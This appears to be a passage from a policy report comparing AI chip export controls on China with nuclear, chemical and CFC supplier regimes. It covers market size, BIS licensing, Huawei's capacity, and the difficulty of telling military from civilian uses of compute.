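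By 2030 China's own production would matter most. Under strict enforcement the ratio would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chipmakers expanded slowly, but only 5 to 1 if they expanded fast. In Rhodium's looser scenario, where Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies, the ratios would be 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. Strict enforcement would thus more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grew slowly, and raise it by about two-thirds if production grew fast. That growth depends partly on separate controls on the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers need.

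## Can a club afford to refuse buyers in so large a civilian market?

A club that refuses to sell AI chips to China leaves Chinese chipmakers many customers, whose money can pay for the factories they need to expand. Nuclear suppliers had less reason to worry about this, because few buyers other than governments and power companies want a centrifuge, while almost every large technology company in China wants AI chips. A big market also makes refusals harder for suppliers, who give up more income each time and have more applications to read.

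### How the markets compare

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Data-centre products, mainly AI chips and the equipment that connects them, brought in $107.6 billion, or nearly $1.2 billion a day. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

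The closest nuclear equivalent is uranium enrichment for power stations. Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to raise the share of the useful isotope. The world's reactors need about 50 million SWU a year, which would cost about $10 billion at recent prices of around $200 each. The true figure is probably lower because many power companies have older, cheaper contracts. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $10 billion in about nine days.

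CFCs were also a fairly small business, counting only the gas. Factories made about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 and sold it for roughly $1.50 to $2 a kilogram. American consumer prices have tripled since then, so this would be $5–7 billion a year today. The Australia Group lists the chemical precursor phosphorus trichloride because it can be used to make nerve agents, but manufacturers use several hundred thousand tonnes a year for pesticides, flame retardants and other ordinary products. At about $1,000 a tonne, the whole output is worth well under $1 billion a year, and many listed precursors have much smaller markets.

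| Market | Approximate volume | Approximate value in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre products, at the rate of the quarter to October 2026 | 10 million processors a year | $430 billion a year |
| Uranium enrichment, worldwide | 50 million SWU a year | $10 billion a year |
| CFCs, worldwide, 1986 | 1.1 million tonnes a year | $5–7 billion a year |
| Phosphorus trichloride, worldwide | Several hundred thousand tonnes a year | Under $1 billion a year |

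The number of processors is based on the assumption that Nvidia earns about $40,000 for each one, including its share of the surrounding system. The other values are also rough, but the gaps are too wide for any plausible correction to close.

For CFCs, though, the price of the gas greatly understates what was at stake. A refrigerator contains a few dollars' worth of refrigerant and is useless without it. In the late 1980s American industry estimated that $135 billion of installed equipment in the United States (about $400 billion in today's money) depended on CFCs. That is close to a year of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the current rate. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol therefore took on a large civilian market, and the difference from chips is one of degree.

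The gap is much wider for nuclear materials and listed precursors. The nuclear group's dual-use list is a partial exception because it includes some machine tools, and the world buys roughly $80 billion of those a year. But the group controls only the most precise ones. An equivalent rule for AI chips would leave most of the market uncontrolled, whereas BIS's 2023 threshold covered nearly every leading AI chip on sale.

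### What it costs to refuse China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would deny a licence to export a leading AI chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it is under both limits. It does arithmetic no faster than the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it does not qualify.

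The exporter has to certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. It also has to certify that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. If all the chips were H200s, for example, a company would have to supply two million to American customers before it could send one million to China.

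An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before going to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on entry. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

Faced with a market as large as China's, the United States moved from prohibiting sales to allowing limited sales subject to a tariff. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol, which set quantities and lowered them over time, than to the approach of the nuclear suppliers, who mostly decided whether a country could have an item at all. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which the nuclear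 and chemical licensing systems were not designed to create.

Chinese companies wanted AI chips in very large numbers. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. At roughly $27,000 each, the price of an H200, the requests were worth about $90 billion and the approvals about $24 billion. These are upper estimates, because some of the chips were probably cheaper models. Even so, the requested sales were worth several times the annual revenue of the whole uranium enrichment industry.

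The approvals BIS gave between December 2025 and May 2026 included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Officials had discussed a cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese buyer, half the number approved for Tencent. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that the cap would also count AMD's MI325, a chip of similar ability.

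In July Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of these chips had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was moving from Washington to Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers under its own licences. Most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

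On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts licensed sales for the quarter at $2.4 billion. It also says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

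So far, refusing China has cost Nvidia less than the size of the market suggests. In one quarter, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, yet that revenue was more than double what it had been a year earlier. As long as memory and factory capacity are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips it withholds from China to other buyers. If production catches up with demand, refusing China will cost more, because sales to other buyers will no longer make up for the lost ones.

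The nuclear suppliers also found large sales harder to refuse. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Press reports at the time valued the deal at about $4 billion, or some $25 billion in today's money, which is about the value of the chips that BIS approved for China. The Carter administration pressed West Germany to cancel the deal. West Germany refused, although it promised not to sell any more reprocessing plants. France gave up its much smaller contract with Pakistan. Neither government based its policy on one contract alone, and Brazil did accept safeguards on what it bought. But the episode shows that a supplier club could face this problem long before AI chips.

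When governments restricted CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, refrigerator makers still needed a refrigerant, so large producers such as DuPont could keep many of their customers by selling them a substitute, usually at a higher price. A chip company barred from selling to Tencent, by contrast, has no harmless substitute to offer unless governments accept a weaker chip as one. Without one, Tencent can buy from Huawei instead.

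### Licensing millions of chips

Every licence requires an official to read an application, check the buyer and often consult other departments. In the 2023 fiscal year BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average. The average rose to 62 days in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry-group survey that cites BIS's reports to Congress. Members of the American chip industry's trade association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of that year, even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan.

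The delay occurred even though BIS received 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to a person familiar with its work quoted in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics. The bureau's licensing unit had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, and a government shutdown stopped work for 43 days. Several people also said that Kessler insisted on being able to veto almost every licence, though the person familiar with the bureau's work denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but it had not assessed its long-term staffing needs, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

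In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have given this office a much larger task by requiring licences for AI chips almost everywhere in the world, including allied countries. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March that the draft's conditions grew stricter with the size of the installation.

| Size of the installation | Condition under consideration |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a cluster |
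| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American data centres, or security guarantees |

The two middle tiers resemble the nuclear system, in which the buyer's government gives formal assurances and inspectors visit the plant. The top tier has no real nuclear precedent, because the buyer's country would have been able to meet the condition by investing in the supplier's country. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help stop diversion to China. But he called its requirements too broad and said they raised concerns that the government wanted to use them as leverage over allies.

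The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, a little over two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. Freifeld, also of Reuters, quotes an official who said it had only ever been a draft. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. The Biden administration's earlier worldwide rule, from January 2025, would have given allies unlimited access to chips, set limits for most other countries and blocked a third group, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

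A worldwide system would not necessarily overwhelm BIS, because the workload depends more on the number of orders than on the number of chips. Suppose buyers outside the United States buy five million chips a year. If they order 100,000 at a time, BIS gets 50 applications. If they order 1,000 at a time, it gets 5,000, and if they order 100 at a time, it gets 50,000, more than its caseload in 2023. BIS expected its January rule on China to produce only about 100 more applications a year, because a few very large companies do most of the buying.

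The exemption for small installations was therefore essential to the March draft. It would have let officials concentrate on large orders, but someone would still have had to check that buyers weren't combining small ones, because a buyer who wanted 10,000 chips could otherwise order them through a dozen companies.

Regulators reduced the same problem for CFCs by controlling the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies. Thousands of businesses in the United States used CFCs, but only a small number made or imported them. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency gave those producers and importers allowances that limited their total supply, and let the market decide who got it. A chip club could limit output in much the same way at TSMC or the memory makers, but that would not achieve the club's usual aim, which is to keep chips from particular buyers while everyone else gets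 as many as they want.

BIS has since taken a narrower approach to licensing by country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored licence requirements for several existing groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with American headquarters need no licence, but exporters must report them. The exemption removes many large orders from the queue and leaves officials more time for buyers they know less well.

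### A refused market pays for rivals

Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy elsewhere. A chipmaker with guaranteed customers can sell its early, inferior chips and use the income to improve them. Its customers also rewrite their software for its chips, which makes them less likely to switch back. In a small market, these sales might bring in too little money to matter, but China's requests for 3.4 million foreign chips give an idea of the demand its own industry could serve.

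Huawei and its Chinese competitors are quickly taking China's AI chip market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI servers. Analysts suggest that Chinese products will supply 90% of domestic demand for AI accelerators (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Eric Xu of Huawei has said that the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Xu relied on Huawei's own data, but the claim is plausible given how little Nvidia has been able to sell there.

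However, a company can gain 90% of the Chinese market with a small supply of chips if its competitors have left. In 2025 Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about three-quarters of an H100's TPP, so the total would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's recent sales were all B200s at $40,000 each, Nvidia would supply that much compute in about a week. The H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong would also exceed Huawei's planned 910C output for the whole year.

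Huawei's newer chips are narrowing the gap in quality only slowly. When the company announced the Ascend 960 in 2025, it promised 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about the speed of an H100, a chip from 2022. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved up the training version by nine months and described a design for joining a million processors. Very large groups of chips can make up for the weakness of each one, though they need more electricity and networking. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

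Memory is one reason. The 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 of them need nearly five million stacks. China's two main memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026. But in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships chips with memory under its own name but has not said who makes it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has found a lasting source or is using up a stockpile.

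The other limit is lithography. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC gets fewer working chips from a given factory, and spending more would not fix this quickly. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn the idea into a machine that factories could rely on, even though they could buy parts from anyone.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an April 2026 Chatham House expert comment, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. One of its examples is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 with an advanced processor that American controls should have made hard to obtain. It describes such products as a rational response by companies to the restrictions. It also cites better algorithms and smuggling, which would weaken the controls even if China never made a good chip of its own.

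The phone is good evidence that Chinese engineers can get further with older machines than many American officials expected, but it is weaker evidence about AI chips. An AI chip is much larger than a phone processor, so it is more likely to contain a flaw, and it also needs expensive memory. Developers need hundreds of thousands of these chips. A factory that wastes a lot of silicon can still make enough processors for a successful phone, but far fewer AI chips than the country's AI companies want.

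China may eventually build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Mass production would take some years more. Lithography will therefore probably keep Chinese chips well behind for the rest of the decade, but what happens after that is much less certain. The concentration of suppliers is temporary, but it may last long enough to be useful.

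The effect of market size therefore depends on what else the suppliers restrict. If they refused to sell chips but kept selling lithography machines and memory, they would give Chinese firms a captive market and the means to supply it. By restricting the machines and memory too, they make it much harder for those firms to use their income to produce chips. Nuclear suppliers faced a milder version of this problem, because refusing to sell a reactor did not create a profitable new centrifuge industry.

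The refusals are only partly responsible for China's chip industry. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, and had wanted to replace imports even before then. Private companies such as Tencent had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with familiar software, but the controls gave them a stronger reason to cooperate with the government.

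The H200 episode also casts doubt on whether suppliers can hold back a rival by selling to its customers. When Washington offered the chips again, Beijing protected Huawei's market by limiting imports. Several large internet companies obtained only about 10,000 of the better chips each, too few to threaten domestic producers. A state with a small market could hardly do this, because its chipmakers would have too few customers to survive.

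### New suppliers in the earlier clubs

The earlier clubs also faced new producers, and they admitted several of them. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly developed its own enrichment technology, and it sold research reactors abroad while outside the NPT. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994, and by 2026 an Argentine ambassador was speaking for the group's chair.

China was a more serious problem for the suppliers' group. In the 1980s and 1990s it helped Pakistan's nuclear programme and supplied Algeria with a reactor that was initially outside safeguards. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts. China promised the following year not to assist nuclear plants outside safeguards, and it joined the group in 2004.

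After joining, China maintained that its earlier agreements with Pakistan allowed it to keep building reactors there, although Pakistan did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The United States and other members objected when China added two more reactors to the project, but they could not stop it because the group acts by consensus. Still, these reactors were under safeguards, and China's conduct was much better than before it joined.

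The Australia Group admitted India, a major chemical producer, in 2018, but China, now the world's largest, is still not a member. China introduced its own export controls on many of the same chemicals in 2002, which shows that a new supplier can adopt much of a club's list without accepting its other rules.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol paid China and India to give up CFCs. Both countries were expanding CFC production in the 1980s, and they did not sign the treaty in 1987 because it offered them little help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund later promised China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories, a total of around $450 million in today's money. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much revenue in about nine hours.

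No fund could buy out China's chip industry on those terms. The Chinese government wants the industry for its economy and its armed forces, whereas CFCs were an old product for which other firms already had replacements. The trade bans that kept outsiders from selling CFCs would also work less well against China, because its chipmakers can't meet domestic demand.

China also has less reason to join a chip suppliers' club than it had to join the nuclear one. Its partners in the nuclear club wanted it to be more careful about what it sold to others, and it had some reason to agree. The NPT already recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state, so joining did not mean helping to deny itself the bomb. The main purpose of American chip controls, however, is to limit China, and it would gain nothing by joining a club with that aim. It might have an interest in common rules on sales to third countries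 or to terrorist groups, but the existing suppliers would probably have to offer it chips in return.

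## Can dangerous uses of a general-purpose chip be told from harmless ones?

Suppliers might be willing to sell China chips for shopping sites and hospitals but not for its armed forces. They would need a way to tell these sales apart. The earlier regimes seldom relied on a buyer's intentions alone, and looked for a measurable property of the material itself where they could.

### How the earlier regimes drew their lines

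About 0.7% of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel enriched to 3–5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. The IAEA's main threshold is 20%, because a bomb made from less enriched uranium would be impractically large. Inspectors can measure whether a sample exceeds it. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared a level of 60%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation. The measurement gave other governments a fact that Iran had to explain, though it did not prove what Iran intended.

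Even this line has exceptions, since some research reactors and submarines lawfully run on highly enriched uranium. It also doesn't separate peaceful enrichment plants from military ones. Enriching uranium to 4% takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90%, and reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths. A plant that makes reactor fuel could go on to make bomb material, so inspectors have to keep coming back.

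The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, based partly on their lawful uses. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 chemicals have "little or no use" for permitted purposes, Schedule 2 chemicals are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals may be. The Australian foreign ministry's *Chemical Weapons a Guide* describes thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, as a solvent for inks and a precursor of mustard gas, and phosgene, on Schedule 3, as a First World War weapon now used to make plastics.

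When deciding whether to control a chemical, the Australia Group's members consider whether anyone has sought it for weapons, whether controls would hinder that, and whether the controls would be practical to enforce. The group has no explicit test of lawful use. Its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) contains 91 chemicals, several of which have large civilian markets. For example, gold mines use sodium cyanide, and triethanolamine is an ingredient of cosmetics. The list omits chlorine, although armies have used it as a weapon. Waterworks and factories almost everywhere need chlorine, and officials could hardly check every shipment.

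Toothpaste contains a little sodium fluoride, which is on the list, but it needs no licence because the group exempts dilute mixtures. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal, exporters can generally ship a mixture without a licence if each listed chemical makes up less than 30% of its weight. The limit is 10% for Schedule 2 chemicals going to countries outside the Convention, and mixtures with Schedule 1 chemicals need a licence at almost any strength. Medical and food-testing kits sent to members of the Convention are exempt if they hold no more than 300 grams of any one listed chemical.

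The members agreed on mixture thresholds in 1994 to make lawful trade easier without opening a loophole. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1995), they left solvents out of the calculation so that nobody could dilute a precursor to get it past customs and extract it afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the 30% threshold again to 24 precursors that the group added in 2020.

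Governments hardly needed to ask how CFCs were used, because a tonne of CFC-11 in the atmosphere destroys the same amount of ozone whether it came from a hairspray or a hospital refrigerator. A cap on total supply was therefore enough. Exemptions depended mainly on whether the gas would escape and whether users had a substitute. H100-equivalents compare different chips on one scale, much as ozone-depleting potential does for gases, but the harm a chip does is not proportional to its computing power.

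### Chips have no such line

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) does not show what the chip is used for. An H100 does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is training a leading model, answering customers' questions or helping to design a missile, and one cluster can do all three in a week. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted computations from prohibited ones, and concludes that verification would need technology that monitors computations as they happen. A centrifuge does not show its purpose either, but it leaves enriched uranium behind, while a chip leaves a file that its owner can encrypt, copy or delete.

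Inspectors could often tell from a cluster's electricity use and network traffic whether it is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. When a cluster serves customers, its workload follows their demand. But both uses are lawful, and a company may not have settled a general model's purpose while training it. The company could finish training in March, sell access to accountants in April and sign a contract with a defence ministry in October.

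### Why mixed uses make agreements hard

Vaynman and Volpe ask in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why states have managed to limit some military technologies and not others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to two properties of the technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the physical differences between military and civilian versions, how much of their development path they share, how differently their users deploy them, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, rivals need closer monitoring to catch cheating, which Vaynman and Volpe call the detection problem.

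Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see others. An inspector in a shipyard may learn a lot about a country's navy, while an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about its tanks.

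| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. Inspectors need to see little and can give away little. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects. Agreements need intrusive inspections, and states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects. States monitor from a distance or restrict inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone". Agreements need intrusive inspections, and states refuse them. Examples: cyber weapons, modern drones |

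To test this, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed category over time, so the data set covers 29 episodes. They found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. The five episodes in the dead zone produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

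The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and because one of the dead-zone cases is motor vehicles, which states had little reason to limit. Technologies that moved from one category to another provide better evidence.

In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze the number of long-range missiles each had. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

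Dangerous and harmless uses of satellites became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had few functions, and American intelligence could tell what they were for, which helped to make the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 possible. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and shipping companies had come to rely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. During the first, in June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on missiles, so bad relations cannot fully explain the failure.

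Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 found the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The technology therefore required intrusive inspections, which states could accept because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. West German officials, for example, worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but not that they would learn about the army.

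The chemical case is closer to chips. Only a few military units specialised in chemical weapons, but almost every industry uses chemicals. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with this through "managed access", which lets inspectors into a site while their hosts lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were used to domestic inspectors and helped write the procedures. Biotechnology companies had newer and more valuable secrets, and they opposed inspections under the biological convention. AI developers guarding their training methods have more in common with biotechnology companies than with chemical companies. Armed forces also use AI far more widely than they used chemical weapons.

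Vaynman and Volpe's data set includes neither AI nor chips, because they left out components and means of production. Their online appendix does rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of what they excluded, and both score low on distinguishability and high on integration. They expect AI itself to fall in the dead zone, because inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI only by examining its inner workings, and states would refuse this because similar algorithms run other weapons and products. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory and likewise concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

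Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies, because other states can observe the effects. They admit that a response would then come only after the damage.

### How far this applies to a supplier club

Most of these agreements were between rivals that limited their own weapons, whereas a supplier club limits what others can buy. Vaynman and Volpe count the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar bodies as arms control agreements, but they note that the violator in these cases is the seller, not the buyer. They also concede that such groups are hard to use as tests, because each covers many technologies and relations among allies may matter more.

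Members of a chip club would have to check whether other members were selling chips they had promised to withhold. This is fairly easy to do without inspecting data centres, because a chip's model number and specifications show whether it is on the list, and sales records show where its maker sent it. The Australia Group has worked for four decades without any formal verification of its members.

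A supplier club that refuses all sales to a country does not need to know how the country would use the chips. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues against AI arms control on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose capability, ill-suited to the counting and capping used for weapons. It sees the real competition as being over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This argument counts against a treaty between rivals, but hardly against a supplier club, which exists to withhold inputs.

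The club loses precision. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 applicants would pass their chips to a weapons programme, and that an official's checks catch 80% of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The official would refuse 16 dangerous buyers and 98 harmless ones, and would approve four dangerous ones. Whenever dangerous buyers are rare and hard to recognise, most refusals will fall on harmless ones. Refusing the whole country would stop all 20 from buying openly, but would also turn away 980 harmless customers.

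A club of chip suppliers that sells on conditions faces Vaynman and Volpe's problem, because checking that buyers comply could expose unrelated secrets. Nuclear suppliers can sell a reactor to a country they do not entirely trust because IAEA inspectors will visit it. A chip club that sold for civilian use only would want similar access to the buyer's data centre, which might also hold bank records, a competitor's unreleased model and work for the defence ministry. Many buyers would refuse, and the club would again have to choose between trusting them and turning them away.

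### Counting chips instead of judging purposes

Officials could ignore purpose and regulate the number of chips and how they are connected. Only a large, closely linked cluster can train a leading model in a reasonable time. The time needed is roughly

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

In a large training run, an H100 typically reaches about 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 operations is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would take 1,000 H100s eight years, but 100,000 could finish it in a month.

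A limit on linked chips therefore separates buyers who could train such a model from buyers who could not. It resembles the 300-gram limit for chemical test kits. It also needs an equivalent of the solvent rule, to stop a buyer from building a large cluster through small purchases. The anti-clustering software in the US draft rule of March 2026 was meant to prevent this.

But the limit cannot separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones. A thousand chips are plenty to run a trained model that looks for weaknesses in a power company's network, or to adapt a published model to military work. And a company with 100,000 chips may use them mostly to recommend videos. The 20% line works for uranium because power stations need fuel enriched to 3–5% and bombs need far more, so there is a wide gap between the two. Chips have no such gap, because the largest civilian users want as many as the most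 worrying military ones.

Larger clusters are easier to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology plants. They are as hard to hide as silos, but the same machines may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. To check that a run stayed within its declared limits, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. The monitor could also use this information to learn how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The inspected country would then restrict the data, which would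 leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which would revive the fear of spying.

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests would have required on-site inspections, and each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two governments ended up banning tests everywhere except underground.

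Better technology might weaken this conflict. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more cautious, noting that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such secrets in six narrowly defined tasks, but not against a hostile state, which could combine the results with satellite pictures and other intelligence. Even a perfect tool of this kind would only confirm facts such as the size of a training run, and could not show what someone will later do with the model.

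Governments could also change how data centres are built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites, and describes this as feasible within one or two years. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets. The separation would deliberately reduce integration, though an army renting computing power from a commercial company would have to move its work elsewhere.

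### Exempting consumer chips and checking the buyer

Many people buy powerful graphics cards to play games, and a club would gain little by licensing each sale. BIS's rules therefore treat chips designed or marketed for data centres more strictly than other chips. The distinction has some physical basis. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and lacks its fast direct links to other chips, but it still does 8-bit arithmetic at about a third of the H100's speed. BIS restricted its sale to China in 2023, and the technology press reported soon afterwards that Chinese workshops were rebuilding the cards to fit into servers. Exempting consumer chips, like exempting toothpaste from controls on sodium fluoride, avoids licensing many harmless sales. But taking the processor out of a gaming card is much more worthwhile than extracting sodium fluoride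 from toothpaste.

The remaining option is to judge a sale by the buyer's identity, which the chemical regime also does. Under the 2001 rules, American exporters needed an end-use certificate to send any quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. How much checking the buyer helps depends on how well a buyer's identity predicts what the buyer will do.

Suppose a licensing officer receives three applications, each for 1,000 H100s, from a country that is neither a close ally nor an excluded state. The buyers are a university, a cloud company and a defence contractor. Each order costs roughly $30 million. Each buyer's chips would draw a little over a megawatt before cooling and fit into one hall of an ordinary data centre, so satellite pictures would be of little help in telling the uses apart.

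| Buyer | What the officer can find out | What the officer cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| University | Its published research, sources of funding and links with military laboratories | Which projects will get time on the chips, and who will use the results |
| Cloud company | Its owners, the location of its data centre and its rules for screening customers | Who its future customers will be and what they will run |
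| Defence contractor | Its military customers and known weapons programmes | Whether the chips will plan aircraft maintenance or design missiles |

The officer can ask all three what networking equipment they are ordering, which would show whether they plan to link the chips into one cluster. Such a plan would not be suspicious, since the university may want to train a weather model and the cloud company may have customers who train their own models.

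With a chemical, the officer could also compare the quantity ordered with the stated use. An ink maker can show how much thiodiglycol goes into a tonne of ink and how much ink it sells, so an order for ten times what it needs would stand out. This check is less useful for chips because almost any quantity of compute is plausible. Researchers with 1,000 chips can usually find work for 2,000, and a cloud company can always say that it expects more customers.

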